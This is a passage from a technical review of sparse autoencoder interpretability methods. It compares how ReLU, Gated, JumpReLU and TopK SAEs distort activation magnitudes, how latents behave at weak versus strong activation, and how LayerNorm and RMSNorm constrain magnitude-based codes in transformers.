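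The scale s and the two biases are learned separately for each latent. The L1 penalty applies only to the number inside the gate, w·h + b₁. The gate is a step function, which provides no gradient, so an extra loss term trains this number to reconstruct the activation vector too. In the single-latent case, this number still settles at a − λ/2, so the gate opens when a exceeds λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a weak activation of 0.3 is measured as 0.3 instead of 0.05, while one of 0.2 is still measured as zero.

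In the original 2024 tests, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction, and their γ was close to 1. As a control, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a standard SAE and relearned only the scale and shift of each latent. This eliminated shrinkage but left most of the performance gap. The penalty had therefore also made the standard SAE's directions worse, and correcting the activation values afterward cannot repair them.

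A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θ for each latent and applies a JumpReLU to the latent's score w·h + b. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that this function is optimal when the penalty is a fixed amount for each active latent. With a single latent whose true activation is a, the loss is a² if the latent is off and λ if it is on, so it should be on when a exceeds √λ. With λ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.71, so a weak but real activation of 0.6 is set to zero.

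Using a penalty that is the same for every active latent, however strongly it activates, matters as much as the activation function. If a JumpReLU SAE is trained with an L1 penalty instead, the best output for an active latent is still z = a − λ/2, and the encoder can learn to produce it.

TopK SAEs train on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty, so training does not reward smaller activation values. They compute a score for every latent, keep the k largest, and replace any negative ones with zero. A weak activation keeps its full value if fewer than k other latents have higher scores, and otherwise becomes zero. The same feature at the same strength could therefore have an activation of 0.3 in a simple sentence and zero in a complicated one.

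BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch of n inputs and keeps the kn largest scores, so an input with many features can use more than k latents. During training, whether a weak activation is kept depends on the other inputs in the batch. Afterwards, users often replace the ranking with one estimated threshold, which removes this dependence.

The table shows the readings for a single latent with λ = 0.5.

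| True value | ReLU with L1 penalty | Gated | JumpReLU with flat charge | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 or 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 or 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 0 |

The thresholds in the Gated and JumpReLU columns can't be compared fairly, because the same λ means something different in each penalty. According to Zhu and colleagues, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both performed better than ReLU SAEs in the original experiments.

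### Re-estimating the magnitudes

One can test for shrinkage directly by keeping the set of active latents fixed and searching for the activation values that best reconstruct the vector. If the SAE's own values are optimal, they should not change. Gao and colleagues introduced this test along with TopK SAEs in 2024. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated it on a small synthetic network that compresses 32 sparse features into eight dimensions. The network represents 22 of them well and drops the rest.

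Bal trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE on the eight-dimensional activations, each with 128 latents, of which about four were active at a time. Re-estimating the values on 5,000 new activation vectors had these effects:

| SAE | Reduction in reconstruction error | Average change in active values |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The L1 result matches the derivation's prediction. The values were too small, and raising them by nearly a quarter on average removed most of the error.

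TopK removes the bias but leaves errors in individual values. Re-estimation removed 65% of the error without changing the average, so some values were too high and others too low. These errors are expected because the encoder computes each latent with a single dot product, which cannot fully correct for interference among 128 directions in eight dimensions. Re-estimation fits all the active latents together, so it would be worth doing before comparing strengths across inputs, even with a TopK SAE.

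The test takes the dictionary and the active set as given, and either can be wrong, so it does not show that the new values are the true strengths of the features. At this level of sparsity, 77% of the well-represented features had a close match among the L1 SAEs' decoder directions, compared with all of them for TopK. When Bal raised k from 4 to 13, TopK's reconstruction error fell to about a thirtieth of its previous value, but only 11% of the features still had a close match. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations very accurately with latents whose values do not measure any of the network's features.

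### Weak activations near a threshold

A threshold avoids shrinkage but creates a jump. If θ is 0.71, a projection of 0.72 stays 0.72, but one of 0.70 becomes zero. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text drops to zero on a paraphrase of it.

For a public JumpReLU SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B, the drop rate depended strongly on how far the original activation was above the threshold:

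| Distance above threshold | Drop rate |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 | 61.8% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 48.5% |
| 0.5–1.4 | 28.6% |
| 1.4–3.1 | 11.3% |
| 3.1–7.6 | 3.8% |
| More than 7.6 | 1.5% |

Any small change can push a value across a nearby threshold, so even a perfectly measured feature would often drop out there, and high drop rates near the threshold do not show that weak activations are meaningless. The sample also contains only latents that were active on the original text, some of them by chance, which raises the drop rates further. Some latents also respond to wording, which a paraphrase changes. The drop rates are therefore closer to an upper limit on measurement error than to an estimate of it. Strong activations were stable in size as well as presence. In the highest band, the average distance above the threshold fell only from 16.5 to 15.5.

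TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small showed the same pattern, with a drop rate of 94.1% for the latents closest to the cutoff and 0.6% for the furthest. Huang and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the share of rare latents that stayed active on a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. The additional latents kept at a larger k have weaker activations, which are nearer the cutoff. These GPT-2 results come from activation vectors averaged over all the tokens in a text, but the SAEs were trained on single tokens, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary use.

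If one level of a magnitude code lay just above a latent's threshold, the SAE would detect that level only on some inputs but a higher level reliably, so the lower level could look like noise.

### Latents that can be negative

The SAEs described so far allow only non-negative activation values, so each latent covers one half of an axis. If "man" and "woman" are at opposite ends of an axis, the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent both.

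Bal's synthetic network contains several pairs of features that point in opposite directions. In the TopK SAE with k = 4, the same latent was the closest match for both features 1 and 8. It was active every time feature 1 appeared alone and never when feature 8 did, even though its direction matched feature 8 almost perfectly apart from the sign. A zero on this latent could therefore mean that feature 8 was strong or that neither feature was present. In five such pairs, setting the latent to a negative value still produced the feature it failed to detect.

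Zhu and colleagues' SAE, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. One of its latents is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the BiJumpReLU, which gives each latent separate learned thresholds for positive and negative scores.

Hu and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE by fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the reconstruction explains. Stability measures whether the decoder directions are distinct enough for the number of latents active at once. If at most K latents are active and no two directions have a dot product as large as 1/(2K − 1), measured in a suitably rescaled space, no other combination of K or fewer latents gives the same vector. Stability is roughly the share of inputs and pairs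 of directions that satisfy this condition. Here are the average percentages for two language models on Wikipedia text:

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, fidelity | Gemma 2 2B, stability | Qwen 3.5 9B, fidelity | Qwen 3.5 9B, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 | 77.4 | 82.8 |
| TopK | 88.7 | 39.3 | 87.1 | 51.1 |
| AbsTopK | 88.1 | 39.1 | 86.4 | 50.7 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 82.7 |
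| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 99.4 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest averages on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Negative values alone do not explain this, because AbsTopK did no better than TopK on these two models, although Zhu and colleagues had found it more accurate in most of their own tests. The low stability of TopK and AbsTopK may also partly reflect the choice of k = 50, which requires dot products below 1/99. An SAE with five active latents would only need them below 1/9.

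Neither measure checks whether the activation values are accurate. If the activation vectors have a mean of zero, shrinking every value in a perfect reconstruction by 10% lowers fidelity only from 100% to 99%. Shrinkage remains a risk for the JumpReLU and BiJumpReLU SAEs because Hu and colleagues trained both with an L1 penalty, which favors smaller values.

It is also unclear whether the two signs of a latent usually have related meanings. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built a two-sided version of the Gated SAE. With half as many latents, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary Gated SAE. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a latent. One latent was active in one direction on "Parent Revolution" and in the other on Murdoch-owned media. This resembles the earlier example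 with Arabic at −1 and chess at +1, which is not magnitude coding. Each sign of such a latent needs its own description, because a single one would be misleading.

### What an SAE would make of a magnitude code

Suppose a layer has a projection of 1 on some direction for Arabic text, 2 for chess notation and 0 for everything else. One latent with activation value z = a reconstructs all three levels perfectly. A second latent would not improve the reconstruction, and it would add to a flat penalty or use up part of a fixed budget. The training loss also does not depend on how later layers use the projection. Training therefore does not favor separate latents for Arabic and chess, even if the language model treats them as unrelated.

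ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU latents could not isolate Arabic along this direction anyway. A latent is active when its score w·h + b is above a threshold, and the score changes at a constant rate as the projection a changes. A latent that is active at a = 1 is therefore also active at a = 2 if its score rises with a, or at a = 0 if its score falls, so it cannot be active only at 1.

TopK is an exception because its latents compete to be active. Suppose two latents compete for one place, with scores of 0.9a + 0.1 and 2a − 2. At a = 1 (Arabic) the scores are 1 and 0, so the latent with the gentler slope is active. At a = 2 (chess) they are 1.9 and 2, so the steeper one is active instead. Each level is reconstructed exactly. However, a single latent can reconstruct both levels just as well, and it outputs exactly 0 at a = 0, where the gentler latent would output 0.1, so nothing in training favors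 using two.

The most likely sign of the code is therefore a latent whose activation values form two peaks, one for each level, but the peaks can be hard to see. If both levels are equally common and have Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, the histogram has two peaks only if the levels are more than two standard deviations apart. With levels at 1 and 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 merges the peaks. If chess is a hundred times rarer than Arabic, its peak may look like a thin tail.

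A threshold can also hide magnitude-dependent meaning. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1.2 would be active for chess and inactive for Arabic. From its activation values alone, it would look like an ordinary chess latent, even though lower projections onto the same direction represent Arabic.

Two latents become more useful if the directions for Arabic and chess differ slightly. Let Arabic be (1, 0) and chess (2, 0.3). An SAE could represent both with nested latents:

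- a latent in the direction (1, 0), with an activation value of 1 for both Arabic and chess;
- a latent in the direction of (1, 0.3), with an activation value of 1.04 for chess and zero for Arabic.

Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96. This pattern is easy to mistake for a general feature and a more specific one, such as "animal" and "dog". Separate latents for Arabic and chess are also possible, because the second coordinate distinguishes them. But to output 1 for Arabic and 0 for chess, the Arabic latent needs an encoder vector such as (1, −6.7), which amplifies random noise nearly seven times.

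A two-sided latent is inactive in the middle of the range and active on both sides, the opposite of an interval readout. In the simplified version of BlueDot's classifier, the projection on the food direction is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the two middle levels mean that the text mentions a country. A BiJumpReLU latent with thresholds at −1.5 and 1.5 would therefore be inactive exactly when the text mentions a country, which researchers would miss if they described the latent only by the texts that activate it.

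Preprocessing can remove the levels before the SAE receives them. For several models, including Qwen 3.5, Hu and colleagues divided each activation vector by its root mean square because differences in activation scale made training unstable in deeper layers, and very large activations can cause similar problems. This division turns (1, 0) and (2, 0) into the same vector, so no latent can distinguish them. Researchers can recover the original length only if they keep the scaling factor and examine it alongside the latents. When other features are present, the levels remain partly visible, but the activation value measures the projection relative to the length of the whole vector.

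A safer way to look for a magnitude code is therefore to use an SAE only to find candidate directions, then project the original activation vectors onto them. This avoids shrinkage and thresholds, but not interference from other features. Two peaks in the projections could come from a magnitude code or from a single feature that usually occurs at two strengths, so distinguishing them requires examining the inputs that produce each peak.

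## What sparse autoencoder latents respond to at low and high activation

Researchers usually name an SAE latent after the inputs that activate it most strongly, so they would miss any second meaning it had at lower activation. To check for one, they sort the activating inputs into bands by activation strength and compare the bands, as in the description test.

The choice of bands affects whether a latent's different meanings can be seen. Suppose a latent has a value near 1 on 990 Arabic texts and near 2 on 10 chess texts. If each of ten bands holds the same number of texts, the top band contains all 10 chess texts and 90 Arabic ones, so it looks like Arabic with some noise. Bands of equal width would separate the two groups, but their width depends on the largest value, so a single outlier at 30 would put both groups in the lowest of ten bands. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*,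 make this objection to an older scoring method that uses equal-width bands.

### Early evidence

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer transformer. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic's share of these tokens rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its value is above 5. Most of the weakest activations are therefore on other text, although Arabic is still about 190 times as common among them as in the training data.

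Some activations only seem off-topic because the label is too narrow. Bricken and colleagues' automatic label for a DNA latent recognized only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The latent and the label often disagreed at lower activations, but the label was wrong in all but two of the cases they examined. For example, it missed a DNA sequence written with spaces. A Hebrew latent, however, did respond weakly to things other than Hebrew, especially languages in other non-Latin scripts.

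Bricken and colleagues also divided each latent's activation range into 11 bands of equal width. One of the researchers scored a sample of these bands for interpretability, without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Higher bands fitted a latent's overall description better than lower ones. The researchers suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the true feature would produce this pattern.

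In 2024 Anthropic studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had a language model rate how relevant each latent's description was to the texts that activated it. The best-known latent clearly responds to the Golden Gate Bridge at high activation. But *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's ratings, the median text that activates this latent is irrelevant to the bridge.

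In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, readers disagreed about whether this matters. One suggestion was to hide all activations below about half the maximum, as if they were noise. The objection was that a later feature may combine several weak activations, and nobody can understand that feature without interpreting them. Hiding weak activations is therefore safe only if later layers ignore them.

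### How scores change between bands

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score latents without writing descriptions, because they doubt that every interpretable latent has a short description. A judge sees five short texts. Four come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, so they activate it at similar strengths, and the fifth does not activate it. The judge has to identify this intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

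The experiments used SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest activation bands. When a language model was the judge, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top band than in the bottom one, but even the bottom band was clearly above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% in the lower bands too. It dropped more steeply for less interpretable latents.

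This version of the test can't detect a second meaning. If the weak examples were all Arabic and the strong ones all chess, the intruder would be easy to find in both bands, and the latent would get an excellent score.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) can detect such a change because it bases each description on 40 examples, four from each of ten activation bands, and tests it on new examples from every band. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. In the lower bands, descriptions of transcoder latents remained more accurate than descriptions of SAE latents. This suggests that the decline in accuracy depends partly on how researchers extract the latents, not only on how the language model represents its features.

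Band-by-band scores for a single latent also need many trials. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder test to 141 latents from a model of protein structure, with six trials per band. If the true accuracy in a band is 50%, the standard error of a six-trial estimate is about 20 percentage points. Six trials per band are enough to report an average over a latent's whole range, as the paper does, but not to find where the latent's meaning changes.

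Zhang and Wang test whether a description of a latent predicts which texts activate it more strongly. A judge reads the description and ranks three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation, and 64.1% for the others. A single description thus often predicts relative strength. This is consistent with most latents having one graded meaning, but it doesn't rule out two, because a description such as "Arabic text, and more strongly chess notation" would also give the right order.

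Simpler scoring methods check only whether a text activates the latent, so they miss most changes in meaning across its activation range. Zhang and Wang showed this with 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and middle activations. Their ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while tests of whether the latent was active scored it higher for at most 22.

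### Comparing weak examples with strong ones

Text that activates a latent weakly is often loosely related to the text that activates it strongly. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give two examples from a model that sorts news articles by topic. One latent activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, the text concerns international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. The other latent activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples include the Huygens space probe, but also someone being "shuttled" somewhere and a mention of the USS Enterprise. Enterprise was also the name of a Space Shuttle, so some of these weak activations seem to come from shared words rather than a shared topic.

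Kerrigan and colleagues consider this pattern common but do not measure its frequency. Their tool also plots the classifier's average prediction against a latent's activation value. For a latent that responds to sports statistics, the probability of the Sports category was high at every value. If a latent's predicted category changed between bands, it would be a good candidate for a second meaning, although the plot shows only a correlation.

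Paulo and Belrose used a second version of their test to compare bands directly. In this version, all five texts activate the same latent, but one comes from a different band. When four texts came from the top band and one from the bottom, a language model found the odd one out 51% of the time. When four came from the bottom and one from the top, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

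This asymmetry is evidence that second meanings are not the usual explanation. If weak activations meant Arabic and strong ones meant chess, a chess text would stand out among four Arabic texts as clearly as an Arabic text would among four chess texts. The result fits better with weak bands that mix on-topic and off-topic texts. The judge then picks an off-topic weak text because it looks more out of place than the strong text, and accuracy falls below chance.

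Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. They also find no clear evidence of latents that simply measure degree, which they would expect to make the test about equally hard in both directions. But these results are averages over many latents. With an accuracy of 13%, as many as one latent in eight could have a clear second meaning, if the judge was always right about those latents and always wrong about the rest. The bands also hold equal numbers of examples, so a rare second meaning at the top, like the 10 chess texts above, could be lost among ordinary activations.

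Another method allows several descriptions for one unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) finds several distinct concepts for a unit that earlier work had given a single meaning. This would be evidence of magnitude coding only if each concept had its own range of activation strengths. If the concepts are mixed at every strength, the unit is merely polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

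### Latents with two peaks

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reports anecdotally that the distribution of a latent's activation values often has several peaks, especially in early layers. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) deliberately included five latents with two peaks in a set of 205 because an earlier write-up had described such latents as particularly high quality, so this proportion doesn't indicate how common they are.

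Their reputation for quality suggests the simple interpretation that the lower peak is background noise, the upper peak is the feature, and the gap makes them easy to separate. One could check for a magnitude code instead by describing the inputs under each peak separately and testing each description on the other peak. Graham and colleagues did not do this, since their benchmark concerns methods for writing text that activates a latent as strongly as possible. Those methods could be adapted to target the lower peak's value, which would provide new examples of whatever it represents.

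### Four explanations of weak, off-topic activations

A latent may be weakly active on text unrelated to its topic because of interference from another feature whose direction overlaps with the latent's encoder direction. If so, removing that feature's contribution from the activation vector should also remove the weak activation.

Alternatively, the latent may represent a broader concept than its name suggests. Kerrigan and colleagues' nuclear weapons latent could represent international conflict, with nuclear weapons as the central or most extreme case. If so, texts should become steadily more related to nuclear weapons as activation rises, and the weak activations should remain when other features are removed.

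These two explanations are hard to separate by reading examples, because related concepts tend to have similar directions. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the similarity of two latents' decoder directions and the similarity of their descriptions. Interference from a separate "troops" feature could therefore also make a nuclear weapons latent activate weakly on texts about war.

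A threshold that is too low could also cause off-topic activations, by letting small, meaningless values through. Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE keeps exactly eight latents active for every token, even if fewer are relevant. If the threshold is the whole problem, the off-topic activations should lie just above it, and a higher threshold should remove them without removing on-topic ones. This can't be the whole explanation for the Arabic latent, because a quarter of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic, and any threshold high enough to exclude the others would exclude these too.

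Finally, the latent may have a second meaning at lower activation. If so, the weakly activating examples should share a topic of their own, and later layers should respond to a low value differently, not just more weakly.

| Explanation | Weak examples | After removing overlapping features | Effect of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Mixed, or related through similar directions | Weak activation disappears | Weaker version of the high value's effect, or none |
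| Broader concept | Related to the strong examples | Weak activation remains | Weaker or more general version of the high value's effect |
| Threshold too low | Mixed, just above the threshold | Depends on where the value came from | Little or none |
| Second meaning | A separate topic | Weak activation remains | A different effect |

The evidence favours some combination of the first three explanations over a second meaning. The asymmetry in Paulo and Belrose's test is the best evidence, because the test covers many latents. The examples from Kerrigan and colleagues and the Hebrew latent also support this, since most of the weakly activating texts are recognizably related to the strongly activating ones.

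It is harder to tell whether interference or a broader concept better explains the off-topic activations. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic latent in a second transformer, which differed from the first only in its random starting values. This latent was more specific to Arabic than the original at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the original latent's off-topic activations therefore seem to be accidents of training, which fits interference better than a broader concept. But both the transformer and the SAE were new, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

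### An experiment that sets the activation value

Weak and strong examples of one latent could look quite different and still have the same effect on later layers, so differences between inputs do not establish a difference in meaning for the network. Zhang and Wang describe a similar case with two latents in the language model Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely activate together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations at the same length, the resulting changes in its output were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.94).

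A more decisive experiment would start with texts on which a latent is inactive. The experimenter would set the latent to a value typical of its low band, then to one typical of its high band, and record how each changes the scores of possible next tokens. If the low value has the same effect as the high one, but weaker, the two sets of changes will have a cosine similarity near 1. A similarity near 0 would suggest a second meaning, but only if the low value has a larger and more consistent effect than random vectors of the same length. Otherwise the low similarity could be noise.

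Another test is to lower the latent from its high band to its low band on texts that activate it strongly. If the low band has its own meaning, the output should shift towards the topic of the weak examples. Both values should stay within the range that ordinary inputs produce, because much larger values can disrupt the model for other reasons. If the low value has no measurable effect, that would count against a second meaning, but the experimenter would still need to remove overlapping features to tell the other explanations apart.

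Bricken and colleagues came closest to this experiment. They removed the Arabic latent's contribution on texts from two activation ranges, one about half as strong as the other. The latent helped the model predict Arabic script in both ranges, and its effect was larger in the stronger one. But the weaker range is still well above the barely active range, where most tokens aren't Arabic. Their transformer also has only one layer, so the latent's effect on the output scores is linear apart from a final normalization. This nearly guarantees that low and high values promote the same tokens.

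None of these studies sets a latent in a deeper model to a low-band value and compares the effect with that of a high-band value. Latents with two peaks would be good first candidates, because the peaks provide the two values to compare.

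## What normalization layers leave of magnitude

In a transformer, a projection in the residual stream reaches the next layer only after normalization. Doubling the whole activation vector doesn't change the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm, because the numerator and denominator of their formulas both double. The next layer therefore receives no information about the vector's overall length. Its biases can't restore that information, because the layer adds them after normalization.

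The small constant ε in the denominator makes the output depend on the input's magnitude, but this effect is rarely important. If the entries have a typical size of 1, an ε of 0.00001 shortens the output by 0.0005%. The reduction reaches 29% only when the typical size falls to about 0.003.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which deletes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), so a feature stored in that direction cannot reach the next layer at any strength. RMSNorm keeps this component because it does not subtract the mean.

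### Ratios and saturation

The size of one component relative to the rest survives normalization. Suppose an activation vector has a component of size a along one direction and an orthogonal remainder of size R. After normalization, the component makes up this share of the vector's length:

share = a / √(a² + R²)

The share is the cosine of the angle between the activation vector and the direction. For R = 10:

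| a | Share of the component | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The component's share levels off as a grows. Raising a from 5 to 10 adds 0.26 to it, while raising a from 20 to 100 adds only 0.10. As a grows, every other feature also becomes weaker in the next layer's input. This is one reason *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against inferring too much from the fact that layers add their outputs to the stream. Later layers respond nonlinearly to a vector added to it.

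A magnitude code in a transformer must therefore be a ratio code. If a magnitude of 5 stands for Arabic and 10 for chess notation, Arabic has a share of 0.45 and chess a share of 0.71 when the remainder is 10. If other features double the remainder to 20, the share of chess drops to 0.45, the share Arabic had when the remainder was 10.

Saturation also limits the number of levels. If later computation can distinguish shares that are 0.2 apart, levels can be placed at shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to projections of 0, 2.0, 4.4, 7.5 and 13.3. A sixth level, at a share of 1, would need an infinitely long component. Without normalization, extending the range of projections always makes room for more levels.

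The onion code would partly survive normalization. Its readout picks the largest of several projections of one vector, and normalization multiplies them all by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest. But the network must then subtract the chosen token at its actual magnitude, which a transformer layer can't determine from its normalized input.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contains a measured case of saturation in the language model Qwen3 1.7B. The experiment added multiples of one direction to activation vectors with an average length of about 1,640. The average cosine with the direction was 0.43 after adding 500, 0.74 after adding 1,500, and 0.90 after adding 3,000. The formula above gives the same three values if the cosine starts at about 0.16, which lies between the paper's averages for wrong answers (0.10) and refusals (0.36).

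The paper's measurements also suggest how much the values in a ratio code would vary as the rest of the vector changes. The standard deviation of the length was 5% of the average for refusals and 19% for correct answers. With this much variation, levels that differ by a factor of two would usually remain distinguishable, but levels 10% apart would not.

### An objection to regions of meaning

A commenter on the polytope account of Black and colleagues objected that normalization should favour directions over regions. Rescaling an activation vector preserves its direction but could move it into a region with another meaning. The scaling factor also depends on every feature present, so it would be hard for a network to control.

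This is a good argument against codes that use a vector's overall length, but a weaker one against ratio codes. As a grows in the table above, the normalized vector turns towards the component's direction, and its angle from the remainder increases from 27 degrees at a = 5 to 63 degrees at a = 20. Neurons in the next layer can switch on and off as the vector turns. In their reply, Black and colleagues accepted that normalization might create a bias towards directions, but pointed out that each layer is still nonlinear.

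The commenter also suggested that a very large component along one direction, which some GPT-2 models seem to have, could carry information about scale through the normalization. If the component is constant, this could work in two ways.

The constant could keep the vector's length nearly fixed. With a constant component of 100 and the same remainder of 10, values of a of 5, 10 and 20 give shares of 0.050, 0.099 and 0.195. The shares are almost proportional to a, so they saturate little in this range. The next layer's weights would have to be larger to make up for the smaller shares.

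The constant could also serve as a bias. If N is the vector's length and c the constant, the normalized vector contains both a/N and c/N, up to a common factor. A neuron with weight 1 on the first and −θ/c on the second receives (a − θ)/N, which is positive exactly when a exceeds θ, whatever else the vector contains. Only the size of the neuron's output depends on N. Three such neurons form an interval readout, so normalization doesn't rule out magnitude codes in principle.

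Real models do have large components of roughly this kind. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a few fixed coordinates with unusually large values at almost every token in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS (*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*). But in a model they trained, the RMSNorm gain for such a coordinate was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others. They conclude that these coordinates contribute little directly and mainly rescale everything else. This makes it less likely that models use them as a bias.

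They prove that the length of the normalized output is at most √(1 − r² + q²r²) times its maximum, where r is the large coordinate's magnitude divided by the vector's length and q is that coordinate's gain divided by the largest gain. With q near zero, this limit is 0.87 for r = 0.5, 0.44 for r = 0.9 and 0.14 for r = 0.99. An earlier layer can therefore weaken all the other features by enlarging this one coordinate.

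Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate after each normalization in a 2-billion-parameter model, so that the model could rescale its activations directly. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the model predicted text slightly better. This supports the idea that the large values had been doing the rescaling. They cite the image generator StyleGAN as a precedent, where outliers also controlled the scale of signals during normalization. However, this kind of rescaling applies the same factor to all features at a token, so it could not by itself give a single direction several meanings.

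### How length affects later layers

Another reply to the objection is that most current models normalize only the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads, and leave the length of the stream itself unchanged. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that a layer produces nearly the same update for two streams with the same direction but different lengths, and that the update has a larger effect on the shorter stream. For example, an orthogonal update of length 10 turns a stream of length 20 by 27 degrees and a stream of length 100 by 6 degrees.

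An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva probably shows this effect. They steered seven language models strongly towards concepts such as positive sentiment, then lengthened the steered vectors by 20% without changing their direction. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the concept barely changed. The next layer receives the same normalized vector at either length, so the benefit must arise as later updates are added to the stream, because they change a longer vector's direction less. Aparin and Gaintseva instead suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information.

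Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were about as accurate on normalized vectors as on the originals, and probes given only the length performed near chance. Length therefore carried almost no information about these concepts. These results concern the length of the whole vector, so a concept could still be encoded in the size of the component along one direction relative to that length.

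### Growth across layers

The residual stream's norm usually grows with depth because each layer adds a vector to the stream. Even an orthogonal update increases the norm, and an update of the same size that points partly along the stream increases it more. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, according to measurements from 2023. It also grows exponentially over long stretches of many other models, although it falls in parts of some Pythia models.

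At 4.5% per layer, the length increases almost fivefold over those 36 layers. A component that an early layer writes and no later layer changes falls from a share of 0.45 to 0.09. The length doubles about every 16 layers, so a component of 2 will have the same share 16 layers later as a component of 1 has now. A magnitude code would need different thresholds at different depths. Networks could learn these, since the average growth is predictable. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the normalization gains of ordinary language models already vary systematically with depth.

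One proposed explanation for the growth is that features are hard to delete. To cancel a vector, a layer has to write its negative at the same size, but normalization hides that size. Writing new features at a larger size is easier, because normalization then shrinks the old ones. Models can still delete some information. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write vectors that point partly against the residual stream, which they interpret as erasing features.

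They also found that layers in the second half, apart from the last few, contribute much less relative to the stream's length. Larger weights could compensate for the stream's growth, but training usually penalizes large weights through weight decay. The growth can therefore limit how much late layers change the stream, in addition to making early features harder to detect.

### Other placements of normalization

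How much the stream grows depends on where a model normalizes. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three placements of the normalization layers in models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. In the table, x is the stream, F is an attention or MLP block, and variance is roughly the squared length divided by the number of dimensions.

| Placement | New stream | Variance across layers after training |
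|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Norm(x + F(x)) | Roughly constant |
| Pre-LN | x + F(Norm(x)) | Grows exponentially |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Grows roughly linearly |

The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalizes the stream itself, so the stream's overall length cannot carry information from one layer to the next. Modern transformers usually use Pre-LN. With Pre-LN, the stream's variance grew linearly with depth at the start of training, and this growth became exponential as the models learned.

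Kim and colleagues report that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use Peri-LN. If activation variance grows linearly with depth from zero, activation length grows with the square root of depth, and would increase 2.9 times between layers 5 and 41, compared with almost five times in GPT-2 XL. Early features still fade, but more slowly. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of Peri-LN activations grows at most linearly with depth, while Pre-LN has no such bound.

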